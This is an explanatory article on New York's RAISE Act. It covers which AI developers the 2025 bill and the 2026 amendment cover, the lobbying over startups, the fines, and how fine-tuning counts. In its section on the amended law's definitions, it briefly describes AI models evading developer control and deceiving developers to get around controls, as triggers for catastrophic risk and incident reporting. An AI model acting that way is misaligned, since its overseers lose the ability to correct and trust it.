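# Does New York's RAISE Act cover only a handful of AI giants?

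## The bill and what each side said about its reach

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law that requires companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence models to publish plans for preventing disasters and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Its sponsors were two Democrats, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, a former employee of the data company Palantir who holds a master's degree in machine learning. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025 and, under an agreement with Governor Kathy Hochul, replaced its text in early 2026. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. For most of that time, the sponsors said the law would cover a few very large developers, while opponents said it would crush startups.

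The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that the legislature passed (from here on "the 2025 text"), defines "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Gounardes (2025) noted in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* that many developers had already promised to write safety plans, but they had no legal duty to do so. In Transformer's October 2025 article *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores said that companies had not lived up to the spirit of their 2023 commitments to the White House. He argued that a law would supply "a countervailing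 force to the extremely strong incentive to take a shortcut".

Under the 2025 text, a covered company had to write a safety and security protocol before deploying a model, publish it with sensitive passages removed, keep its test records, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* ("the amended law"), keeps the published safety plan and the 72-hour deadline. It drops the ban on risky deployment and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

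### How the law measures a model

Both texts sort models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. In training, a developer runs data through a model and repeatedly adjusts its numerical parameters, called weights, until its output improves. Each arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP.

Both texts set a threshold of 10^26 operations. A chip performing a million billion operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach it, while ten thousand such chips working together would take a little under four months. The 2025 text adds a dollar test based on the cost of renting that much computing.

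In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a large existing one, often by collecting the large model's answers to many questions. The smaller model can come close to the larger one's abilities with a fraction of the computing, so a rule that counted only the computing operations used in training would leave it out. The 2025 text therefore has a separate clause for distilled models, which critics emphasized.

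### From bill to law

Bores introduced the Assembly version on March 5, 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY A06453* (2025), and Gounardes introduced the Senate version on March 27. The sponsors then revised the bill twice, in reprints of June 3 and June 9, though BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) lists the second under June 10. The June 3 version, still on the New York State Senate's website, required every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year. The sponsors removed that requirement in the second reprint. The Senate passed the bill on June 12 by a near-unanimous vote, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*.

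A New York governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill, starting when she asks for it. Hochul waited until December to ask, so months passed with no visible action. Besides signing or vetoing the bill, she could seek a chapter amendment. As MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains, the governor negotiates changes with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor, and signs the original on the understanding that the legislature will pass a second bill containing them. Such changes can be technical, but in this case they replaced the whole article.

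In the second week of December, Hochul's office sent back a version with the original text crossed out. Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* that, according to people who had seen it, the new wording was nearly identical to SB 53, the AI safety law California had adopted that September. After further bargaining, Hochul signed the June bill, unchanged, on December 19. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The sponsors' statement that day, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), describes the replacement they had agreed to, not the text Hochul had just signed.

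The legislature passed the chapter amendment in the new session. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The 2025 text was to take effect 90 days after becoming law, but the amendment moved the date to January 1, 2027.

### The sponsors' claim

Gounardes's office made the supporters' case on the day of the Senate vote, writing that the law "only applies to the largest AI companies that have spent over $100 million" on computing to train advanced models. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, a newsletter issue from later that month, attributed the line to the bill's authors jointly and contrasted it with the industry's first protests.

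Bores described the bill's targets in the same way. He told Transformer that he had given an early draft to the top AI companies affected by the bill a year earlier, then a second draft in December 2024, and that some had given substantive replies. On the day of the signing he said that the public should be in charge of the future, "not a handful of AI giants". That remark was more about power than legal coverage, but it matches how both sponsors described the companies they were regulating.

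### Three claims from the critics

The critics' statements are similar but contain three separate claims: that the bill covers startups now, that it will cover them later, and that it hurts startups it does not cover. The first depends on the wording of the bill's definitions. The second depends on how fast training budgets grow and how prices change. The third depends on how the covered developers, and investors in other companies, would respond to the law.

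Several opponents wrote as if startups would have duties from the start. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying coalition of startups and venture capital firms, warned on its undated campaign page, *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, that the act would "crush small startups with compliance burdens" and treat them the same as the largest firms. On a petition page, *Stop the RAISE Act*, the network added that penalties for unclear violations could force early-stage startups to shut down. In a Tech:NYC (2025) statement on June 18, Julie Samuels, the president of the city's technology trade group, complained of heavy compliance burdens on businesses, "especially startups and smaller companies". She was speaking of several bills at once, but RAISE was the only one she named.

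Marc Alessi, a former assemblyman who runs the state's association of business incubators, made a similar charge while Hochul was weighing the bill. He wrote in *New York needs balance in AI*, an op-ed first published in the Times Union of Albany, that the bill would "force new liabilities on startups" and that its mandates risked "crushing New York's tech ecosystem". The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, supplied the most quoted phrase when it told Hochul in June 2025 that the bill would "be an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups. That could mean the bill would regulate startups directly or just that it would worsen the business climate. Jack Clark of Anthropic, which develops very large models, also saw a risk to smaller companies.

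The prediction about later coverage came mainly from the American Innovators Network. "So every startup will eventually be covered," the network wrote, citing the clause on distilled models and the way training costs add up over a company's life. It also expected cheaper and more collaborative training to bring more organizations under the law. In the same short passage, the network stated that the law puts startups under the burdens of Big Tech, so a reader could think both were already true.

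Other critics worried more about companies that the act would not regulate directly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, called for a veto in June 2025 and argued in its statement that the bill would make developers answer for what third parties do with their models. It expected the most damage among publicly shared models, which startups download and build on. A large developer that fears such liability has a reason to stop sharing its models. If it did, a startup with no duties under the act would lose the model its product is built on. The AI Alliance, which represents open-source developers, wrote in its June 10 statement of opposition that the act would "inadvertently stifle" startups and that the amount of computing is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

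NetChoice, another trade association, gave the broadest version. In his June 17 letter, *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (2025), policy director Patrick Hedger predicted a "chilling effect" on AI research in New York as companies moved money from innovation into compliance. He did not mention startups. Alessi gave another version in his op-ed, where he expected costs for small and medium-sized businesses that only use AI systems.

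Two earlier letters criticized a previous version of the bill. In May 2025 the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the R Street Institute and six other signers argued, in *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, that reviews and yearly audits before release would be barriers to entry for "upstart" developers. On May 29 a group of New York venture capitalists sent a letter, published by Empire Report as *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025), that predicted bottlenecks in the young auditing industry and a "crushing burden" on open-source work. The bill no longer required audits when the legislature voted on it, but the signers' objections to liability don't depend on that requirement.

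Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates), ran the December advertisements against Bores, who was by then running for Congress in Manhattan. They attacked the RAISE Act as a law that would "fail to keep people safe" and "crush jobs", as Axios reported, but had little to do with startups.

Tech groups softened their tone after Hochul secured her changes. Vanessa Day, who directs the American Innovators Network, said in the *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* that she appreciated amendments recognizing "the unique needs of Little Tech". Her remaining complaint was the growing patchwork of state rules that small developers would have to navigate. Tech:NYC thanked the governor for her leadership.

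### Who paid for the campaign

The American Innovators Network launched on April 2, 2025, four weeks after Bores introduced his bill. Axios' *Little tech launches new policy coalition* (2025) listed the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator among its founders, along with AI companies such as Anyscale and Sourcegraph. The network presented itself as representing small firms against large ones. In its launch release, Luther Lowe of Y Combinator said that "six or so huge companies" should not be dictating policy in statehouses. By June the network was planning to spend "north of six figures" against the RAISE Act and other New York AI bills, according to City & State's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025).

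Transformer traced where much of the money went. State disclosure records showed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 for 2025. One of them, with the firm J Strategies, provided for recruiting local people to "champion responsible AI" and for online petitions. The network also bought advertisements:

- almost $60,000 on Google advertisements against the RAISE Act, which Google had shown more than 6 million times since late June;
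- between $57,000 and almost $70,000 on Facebook advertisements from the start of June to early August, with about 2 million showings.

The lobbying contracts covered the network's work across the state, not just on the RAISE Act, and only some of the Facebook advertisements named the bill.

Leading the Future worked on a larger scale than the network and shares a backer with it. The Decoder's *Tech investors and AI firms are launching a US political network* lists the group's backers as Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the AI company Perplexity and the investor Ron Conway, who had also signed the venture capitalists' letter in May. The group planned to spend over $100 million nationwide. City & State (2026) reported that the group's affiliate Think Big spent nearly $120,000 airing the first advertisement against Bores in December, then $326,000 on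 a second about his work with Palantir.

The sponsors said in their December statement that lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent "millions" trying to kill or weaken the bill, but they gave no breakdown. The spending that Transformer and City & State had documented by then totals about half a million dollars. That total covers only two groups, and other trade associations were also lobbying against the bill.

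The bill's supporters also had organized backing. Transformer listed labor groups, startups, investors and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, as supporters, and cited polling in which 84% of New Yorkers favored the legislation. Startups and investors were therefore on both sides. On December 12, a group of New York parents urged Hochul to sign the bill as passed, in a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025). Some of them had lost children to what they called the harms of AI chatbots and social media. Supporters of regulation also had a super PAC network for the 2026 elections. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* reported that this network and its industry-funded rival each planned to help elect lawmakers who shared their views on AI.

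Bores lost his congressional primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

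## Who the bill covered as passed in June 2025

Whether startups would have had duties from the start depends on section 1420 of the 2025 text, which contains the definitions. The version that the New York State Senate passed defines a "frontier model" and then puts duties on only one kind of company, a "large developer" of such models. A model is a frontier model if it meets either of these tests:

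- its training took more than 10^26 operations and had a compute cost above $100 million; or
- its developer made it by knowledge distillation from a model that meets the first test, at a compute cost above $5 million.

A large developer is a person or organization that has trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Several companies acting together count as one, and the definition excludes government bodies.

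Under the bill, "compute cost" means the cost of the computing used in a model's final training run, at the average published prices for cloud computing in the United States when training began. The developer must make a reasonable estimate of this cost. Companies that own their chips or rent them at a discount use the same published prices. The figure excludes salaries, data and earlier experiments.

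An undistilled frontier model costs more than $100 million by definition, so any company that trains one becomes a large developer immediately. The running total matters only for companies whose frontier models are all distilled.

The text also defines distillation narrowly, requiring the smaller model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one. AI companies often distill their own flagship models to make cheaper versions. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) gives OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as examples, and adds that OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling ChatGPT. The clause applies in both situations, regardless of who owns the larger model.

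The bill did not treat accredited colleges and universities as large developers "to the extent" that they were doing academic research. A university that trained a model to sell it would therefore not have been exempt for that work.

If a developer transfers all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, the buyer becomes the large developer and takes on the duties. This is the only way a company can acquire duties without training a model. Downloading a freely shared model or paying for access to one doesn't count, because the original developer keeps some rights.

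The act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A California company has the same duties as a New York company if New Yorkers use its model.

### Five invented companies

The following five companies are invented, and all of them have customers in New York.

| Company | What it has done | Trained a frontier model? | Large developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
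| A | One training run of 2×10^26 operations at a compute cost of $150 million; revenue of $2 billion | Yes | Yes |
| B | The same training run; no revenue | Yes | Yes |
| C | One distilled frontier model at a compute cost of $6 million | Yes | No |
| D | Builds a product on another company's model | No | No |
| E | One training run of 1.1×10^26 operations at a compute cost of $70 million; revenue of $50 million | No | No |

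A and B get the same result because the 2025 text has no revenue test. B could be a two-year-old startup whose investors paid for one very large training run, and it would still need to write and publish a safety protocol before deploying the model. Gounardes described the bill as a law for "the largest AI companies", which is accurate only if size means spending on computing. Most startups fall outside the bill because they spend too little on computing. The text has no exemption for startups, although The Decoder's *New York may soon require AI giants to publish safety protocols* reported that they would be exempt.

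Company C has trained a frontier model but is far below the $100 million total. It would need 17 such models, with a combined compute cost of $102 million, to become a large developer. Until then, neither C nor the company that trained the larger model has any duties for C's model, although the other company's safety protocol must consider whether others could use its own model to create a dangerous new one. Read literally, the rule for buyers would make anyone who bought C's model outright a large developer, even though C isn't one. The sponsors probably had only sales by large developers in mind.

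The bill does not cover Company D, however large its business becomes. On the most natural reading, the company could also adjust the weights of the model it builds on without taking on duties under the bill, unless its own training run cost more than $100 million.

Company E meets the operations test but not the cost test. At the same price per operation, it could train a model with almost 1.6×10^26 operations before the cost reached $100 million.

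### What changed between March and June

The bill's first version, the New York State Senate's version of March 27, might have covered E. It defined compute cost as the cost of the computing used in "training a model", without the words "final training run", so a court could have counted trial runs and failed attempts. If E had spent $40 million on those before its $70 million final run, its compute cost could have come to $110 million, which would have made it a large developer.

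The March version also used the $5 million figure differently. Any model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model, whatever it cost. A large developer was a company that had trained at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million and had spent over $100 million in total on frontier models. Moving the figure made little difference to which companies had duties, because the $100 million total stayed in place. It mainly changed how many of their models the duties covered. Under the March wording, a large developer needed a safety protocol even for a distilled model that cost a few hundred dollars to train.

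Under the older wording, cheaply distilling a frontier model was not enough to make a company a large developer. One reader of *RTFB*, Zvi Mowshowitz's clause-by-clause commentary on the bill, misread this. The reader imagined a hedge fund that had spent $100 million training specialized models, at least $5 million of it on one model, and an intern there who distilled one of Meta's largest models for a couple of hundred dollars. The reader thought the new $5 million minimum was needed to keep the fund outside the law. The older wording already excluded the fund, unless one of its specialized models had passed both the 10^26 and $100 million tests. Its other spending wasn't on frontier models, and the intern's model cost far too little to make the fund a large developer.

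The sponsors made a third change that mattered more to newcomers. The March version would have required any company planning a training run that would make it a large developer to write and publish a safety protocol before starting. The bill as passed dropped that requirement, so company B would have had until it deployed the model to write and publish one. Deployment includes a company's own use of the model, except for training, testing and legal compliance.

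The final version, which came three days before the Senate vote, redefined compute cost and moved the $5 million figure, and some lawyers missed the changes. In March 2026, Cooley was still attributing the older definitions to the law Hochul had signed, along with annual audits and whistleblower protections that the sponsors had also cut. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) gives the correct definitions. The Senate's website may explain the confusion, since another reader of Mowshowitz's commentary noticed that the site's link to the full text led to an older version.

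### Would every startup eventually be covered?

The American Innovators Network based its prediction partly on an expectation that training would become cheaper, but it also made three claims about the bill's wording.

The $100 million in training costs accumulates over a company's entire life. The 2025 text has no time limit, so a company would add the cost of a frontier model trained in 2025 to the cost of one trained in 2035. But only spending on frontier models counts toward the total. A startup that spent $500 million training ordinary models over fifty years would still have a total of zero under the act.

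The network also claimed that the costs include all the research a company devotes to building its models. That is incorrect, because the bill's text defines compute cost as only the cost of computing for the final training run. The March wording would have given the network a better argument about trial runs, but it too covered only computing used in training. The network probably wrote its page after the legislature passed the narrower definition, since the page urges readers to ask Hochul for a veto.

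The last claim was that the law applies to distilled models costing "just $5 million". The law does cover such models, but spending $5 million on one does not make a company a large developer. A company like C could become a large developer through distillation alone only if it spent over $100 million on models that each cost more than $5 million and roughly matched the abilities of a much larger model. A company that is already a large developer needs safety protocols for its cheaper distilled models too.

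A startup can operate for decades without training a frontier model, so the wording doesn't imply that every startup will eventually be covered. Mowshowitz made the opposite claim about the 9,000 New York AI startups that the Chamber of Progress said it was worried about, writing that "exactly zero" of them would have to do anything. That is right for startups like C, D and E but would be wrong for any startup like B, and the definitions alone don't show whether New York has one.

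### Fines and "smaller companies"

After the bill passed, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that the state could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor, technical violations. In a comment that Transformer quoted, he wrote that this "represents a real risk to smaller companies". He also thought that a developer might get no chance to correct a deficient safety plan before the state acted.

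Bores called this misleading. He replied that the bill applied only to companies spending over $100 million on the final training runs of frontier models, "a very small, highly-resourced group", and that courts typically reserve maximum fines for severe violations. He opposed giving companies a right to correct violations before facing penalties because he thought it would make enforcement ineffective.

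Bores was right about who could face a fine, since companies C, D and E could not. The text gives both sides some support on the size of the fines. The stated fines are maximums, and the final version added that penalties depend on the severity of the violation. But no clause rules out a heavy fine for a minor breach, and because the maximum is the same for every large developer, it is hardest on the smallest of them.

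The March version had set the maximum fine at 5% of a company's total compute cost for a first violation and 15% for later ones, or $7.5 million and $22.5 million for company B. The flat limits of $10 million and $30 million are higher than the old ones for developers whose total is below $200 million and lower for those above it. A developer that had spent $2 billion could have faced a first fine of $100 million under the March version. Clark had a point if he meant companies like B, but most people would not think of a company with a $150 million training run when they read "smaller companies".

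### Startups that depend on open models

The best argument that the bill would have hurt startups, even if it gave them no duties, is that large developers might stop releasing the open models (those with freely downloadable weights) that many startups build on. In its *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025), the Consumer Technology Association acknowledged that the bill was meant for the largest models but still expected a "major chilling effect" on New York's AI economy for this reason.

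CCIA (2025) argued in a June 3 letter to Assembly leaders that open models were a special case. The developer of a closed model deals directly with its users and can agree on terms with each of them. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable equipment can run or modify the model, and the developer has little control over what they do. CCIA said that if a mechanic modifies an engine and it explodes, the mechanic is liable, not the engine maker. The AI Alliance expected developers to forbid New York companies to use their open models, which would force those companies to pay for a substitute or work with outdated models.

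How much a developer has to fear depends on what the state can hold it responsible for, and here the 2025 text is narrower than the critics suggested. Only the attorney general can sue under it. When another person causes the harm, it counts against the developer only if all of these conditions hold:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm;
- the other person's conduct was a probable consequence that the developer could reasonably have foreseen;
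- a different design, better security or better safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

The March version required only that the developer had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The final version also lets a developer argue in court that someone else was responsible, which partly addresses CCIA's point about the mechanic.

The bill still gives developers some reason to withhold open models. Its ban on risky deployment applies to them too, since deployment includes making a model available for others to copy and modify. Large developers must also describe in their safety protocols how they test for dangerous modifications. The Decoder reported that the bill doesn't hold companies liable for models that others later modify, but no clause exempts them from that liability. Developers can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so keeping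 the weights private may be the only adequate safeguard for a model with dangerous abilities.

That is arguably what the law was for. The harder case is a model that is probably safe. Hedger complained that terms such as "unreasonable risk" and "reasonably foreseeable" are too vague for a developer to know in advance what they require. A cautious developer might then withhold a model that the state would never have objected to, and startups would needlessly lose access to it.

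According to The Decoder, Bores doubted the prediction that companies would stop offering their models in New York, because the state has the third-largest economy in the country and leaving it would make little economic sense. His reply is convincing for paid services but weaker for open models, since a developer that gives a model away loses little direct revenue by excluding New Yorkers. On the other side, CCIA, the AI Alliance and the Consumer Technology Association identified a plausible incentive to withhold models, but none of them named a developer that planned to do so or gave evidence that the incentive would be strong enough to change what developers released.

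### CCIA's complaint about contracts

Open-source licenses usually release the developer from liability for what users do with the software. In its June 3 letter, CCIA also wrote that the bill would void such terms and that open-source developers "cannot function" without them.

The bill did contain a clause on liability at the time. The March version voided any contract term that waived liability for violating the act, or that shifted this liability to users in exchange for access to a large developer's products. The New York State Senate's June 3 version kept the clause. The clause was still narrower than CCIA's description, because it covered only liability for violating the act, not every harm that a user might cause with a model.

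The sponsors removed the clause in the final version of June 9, so CCIA's complaint about contracts had no basis in the text that passed, but the association kept making it. On June 17 it said the bill would "eliminate the legal protections" that developers use to manage the risk of misuse. In testimony to a Senate committee the following January, CCIA (2026) repeated parts of its June 3 letter almost word for word and described the deleted clause as part of the enacted law. An article in the National Law Review in July 2025 had also presented the loss of existing legal protections as fact. Hedger, whose veto request cites the final version by its number, objected to liability for misuse but didn't mention contracts.

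## Who the law covers after the 2026 amendment

The article that replaced the 2025 text keeps only the threshold of 10^26 operations from the old definition of a frontier model, dropping the $100 million cost test and the clause on distilled models. Section 1420 of the state code, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), now defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is general-purpose, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A model that only forecasts the weather would not count, however much computing its training took.

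A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started training one. A company can therefore have duties before its training run reaches 10^26 operations, if it intends the run to reach that total. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's SB 53, whose definitions are on the legal website Counsel Stack, sets the same two thresholds in almost identical words.

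The revenue test counts all of a company's revenue, not just what it earns from AI or in New York. It also counts the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. A startup that belongs to a big corporation can therefore be a large frontier developer with no sales of its own. A minority investor's revenue doesn't count unless the investor has control. A developer that first passes $500 million during 2027 becomes large on January 1, 2028, and it can lose that status if its revenue falls.

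The amendment also removed the rule that anyone who bought all rights in a frontier model counted as a large developer. It kept an exemption for academic research, but only for accredited colleges and universities in New York State.

### What each tier must do

The lighter duties apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. They come from sections 1421 and 1422, the first of which is on the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) page. A frontier developer must:

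- publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, giving its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use;
- report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred;
- tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if it discovers that such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
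- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk.

Large frontier developers have all of these duties and must also:

- write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a safety plan that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and use outside evaluators;
- review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification;
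- summarize their risk assessments in the transparency report, including the results and the role of outside evaluators;
- send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, normally every three months;
- make no materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their framework;
- register by filing a disclosure statement that lists their business names, addresses, contacts and major owners, and renew it at least every two years;
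- pay a share of the cost of administering the law.

Section 1428, on the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) page, sets the registration and payment rules. It divides the cost "pro rata" among large frontier developers but doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, New York's financial regulator, administers the law. The office opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

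"Catastrophic risk" replaces the 2025 text's "critical harm". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

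The lighter duties would take a startup little work. The basic transparency report could fit on one page, and a developer can include it in the model card it publishes with a new model. Reportable incidents should be rare. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes also counts. Deception by a model is the only incident that counts without actual harm. The model must deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

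The 2025 text set a lower threshold for reporting incidents. Michael Borgia, a partner at Davis Wright Tremaine, pointed out in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that the text required developers to report incidents showing an increased risk of critical harm but did not specify how large the increase had to be.

### Who can be fined

The attorney general can now seek at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of the 2025 amounts. Section 1427 in the New York State Senate's text of the amendment allows these penalties only when "a large frontier developer" breaks the rules. The office can separately charge $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information in one, but only large frontier developers have to file.

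A small frontier developer that failed to report an incident would therefore break the law without risking a fine under it. The law firm Davis Polk also reads the law as limiting civil enforcement to large frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine lists the fines among the provisions for all frontier developers, which doesn't fit the wording of section 1427. The amended law preserves remedies under other statutes, so the attorney general may have another way to act against a small developer. But Jack Clark's warning about multi-million-dollar fines for smaller companies no longer applies, except to companies that are small in computing but have more than $500 million in revenue.

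Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Congress could still block enforcement. A bipartisan draft bill in the House would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

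### The same five companies

| Company | Under the 2025 text | Under the amended law |
|---|---|---|
| A: 2×10^26 operations, $2 billion in revenue | Large developer | Large frontier developer, all duties |
| B: the same training run, no revenue | Large developer | Frontier developer, light duties |
| C: one distilled model at a compute cost of $6 million | No duties | No duties |
| D: builds on another company's model | No duties | No duties |
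| E: 1.1×10^26 operations, $50 million in revenue | No duties | Frontier developer, light duties |

Company A keeps the full set of duties, while B no longer needs a safety plan.

C's model was a frontier model under the 2025 text but no longer is. At the price A paid for computing, $6 million buys about 8×10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. The amended law has no clause that also counts the computing used to train the larger model that C learned from.

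Now that the cost test is gone, E's 1.1×10^26 operations are enough to make it a frontier developer. The American Innovators Network fought the bill and welcomed the agreed amendments, but those amendments gave a startup like E duties that the bill wouldn't have imposed.

The most likely real example of a company like B is Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. In October 2025, the newsletter Transformer named it as a developer that a test based on computing costs would cover even without revenue. Transformer wrote that the company "is thought to be" doing large training runs, which is an outside belief and not a figure from the company. If Safe Superintelligence has started a run meant to pass 10^26 operations, and its 2026 revenue doesn't exceed $500 million, it will have only the light duties when the law takes effect.

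In practice, a developer that keeps its models to itself might have very little to do under the amended law. It never has to publish a transparency report, because a company deploys a model only when it makes the model available to someone else. The 2025 text counted most internal use as deployment too, so it would have required such a company to publish a safety protocol.

At the end of October 2026, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill, known as the RAISE Act 2.0, to cover such companies more fully. It would apply to frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). StateScoop described the definition as an attempt to close a potential gap for well-funded companies that have not yet released products. Company B's $150 million training run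 would not by itself bring it under the new bill.

### Did the amendment narrow the law?

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the amendment "narrows the scope" of developers classified as large, who face the heavier duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* is more cautious, describing the companies under the old test as a "different (and potentially broader)" set.

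The amendment changed which companies have the heavier duties. It removed them from companies like B, which spend heavily on training but earn little, and it can add them for companies that earn a lot but spend less on training. If E had $600 million in revenue instead of $50 million, it would have had no duties under the 2025 text, because its training run cost too little, but it would have all of them under the amended law.

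Counting the light tier, the law now covers more kinds of companies than before. Two of the five had duties under the 2025 text and three have them now, though only A has the full set. However, the 2025 text could have covered developers of specialized models and companies that had spent over $100 million on distilled models alone. The amended law leaves both out unless they also train a general-purpose model above the threshold.

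The sponsors' description of the act as a law for the largest companies fits the heavy tier better than it did in 2025, because a startup with no revenue can no longer be in that tier unless it has a high-revenue affiliate. The light tier has no minimum revenue.

### Does adapting someone else's model count?

Many startups download an open model and train it a little further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. Suppose company D fine-tunes a model that took 2×10^26 operations to train, using another 10^22 operations, or one twenty-thousandth of the original amount. Whether D becomes a frontier developer depends on how two subdivisions of section 1420 interact.

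Under subdivision 9(b), the computing behind a model "shall include computing for the original training run and for any subsequent fine-tuning". D's version therefore took slightly more than 2×10^26 operations in total and is a frontier model. If fine-tuning counts as training, D has trained a frontier model.

But subdivision 8 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. D has used 10^22 operations, one ten-thousandth of the threshold. On this reading, the other company's computing counts toward whether the model is a frontier model, but not toward whether D has duties.

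One argument for the broader reading is that subdivision 8 refers back to the "technical specifications" in subdivision 9, which include the combined count, so D can be said to have "used" all the computing that went into its model. But then the words "has used" would add nothing, because everyone who had trained a frontier model would automatically meet the condition. Courts generally try to give every phrase in a statute some effect. The phrase "intends to use" covers unfinished training runs, but that doesn't explain why the statute also says "has used".

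Subdivision 9(b) also has a sensible purpose under the narrower reading. A developer might train a model with 8×10^25 operations and then improve it with another 3×10^25. Neither stage passes the threshold, but the total of 1.1×10^26 does, so the developer can't avoid the law by treating the stages separately. The narrower reading does leave a gap. If two unrelated companies each carried out one stage, the result would be a frontier model, but neither company would be a frontier developer.

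The narrower reading therefore seems stronger, but lawyers have not settled on it. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) asked whether a company that fine-tunes an open model must count the compute from its original training under SB 53. He answered that the statute "seems to say yes". He relied on the combined count and did not discuss the words "has used". He expected New York's attorney general to face the same question. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, likewise defines the threshold by "cumulative compute" across initial training and later fine-tuning.

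Davis Wright Tremaine's advice on the New York law is closer to the narrower reading. The firm tells companies to check whether their own training exceeds the threshold, or whether they intend it to. It also writes that companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. By that account, D as originally described is not a frontier developer, but the answer is unclear if D changes the model's weights.

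Curl saw problems both with counting the original training and with leaving it out. If it counts, a company that fine-tunes another developer's model may have no way of knowing whether it has passed 10^26, because developers don't always disclose how much computing they used. He gave Alibaba's Qwen models as an example. Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively, could also become a frontier developer if it fine-tuned a large enough version for customer service. If the original training doesn't count, companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, could offer models close to the frontier with little oversight. Curl suggested counting all the computing but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business.

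Even the broader reading would do limited harm to startups. A fine-tuning startup with less than $500 million in revenue would have the light duties and face no fines under the act. Large companies outside the AI industry would bear the heavier burden, because they would need a full safety framework for a model that another company built. The new office can adopt rules, so it could clarify the point before a court has to.

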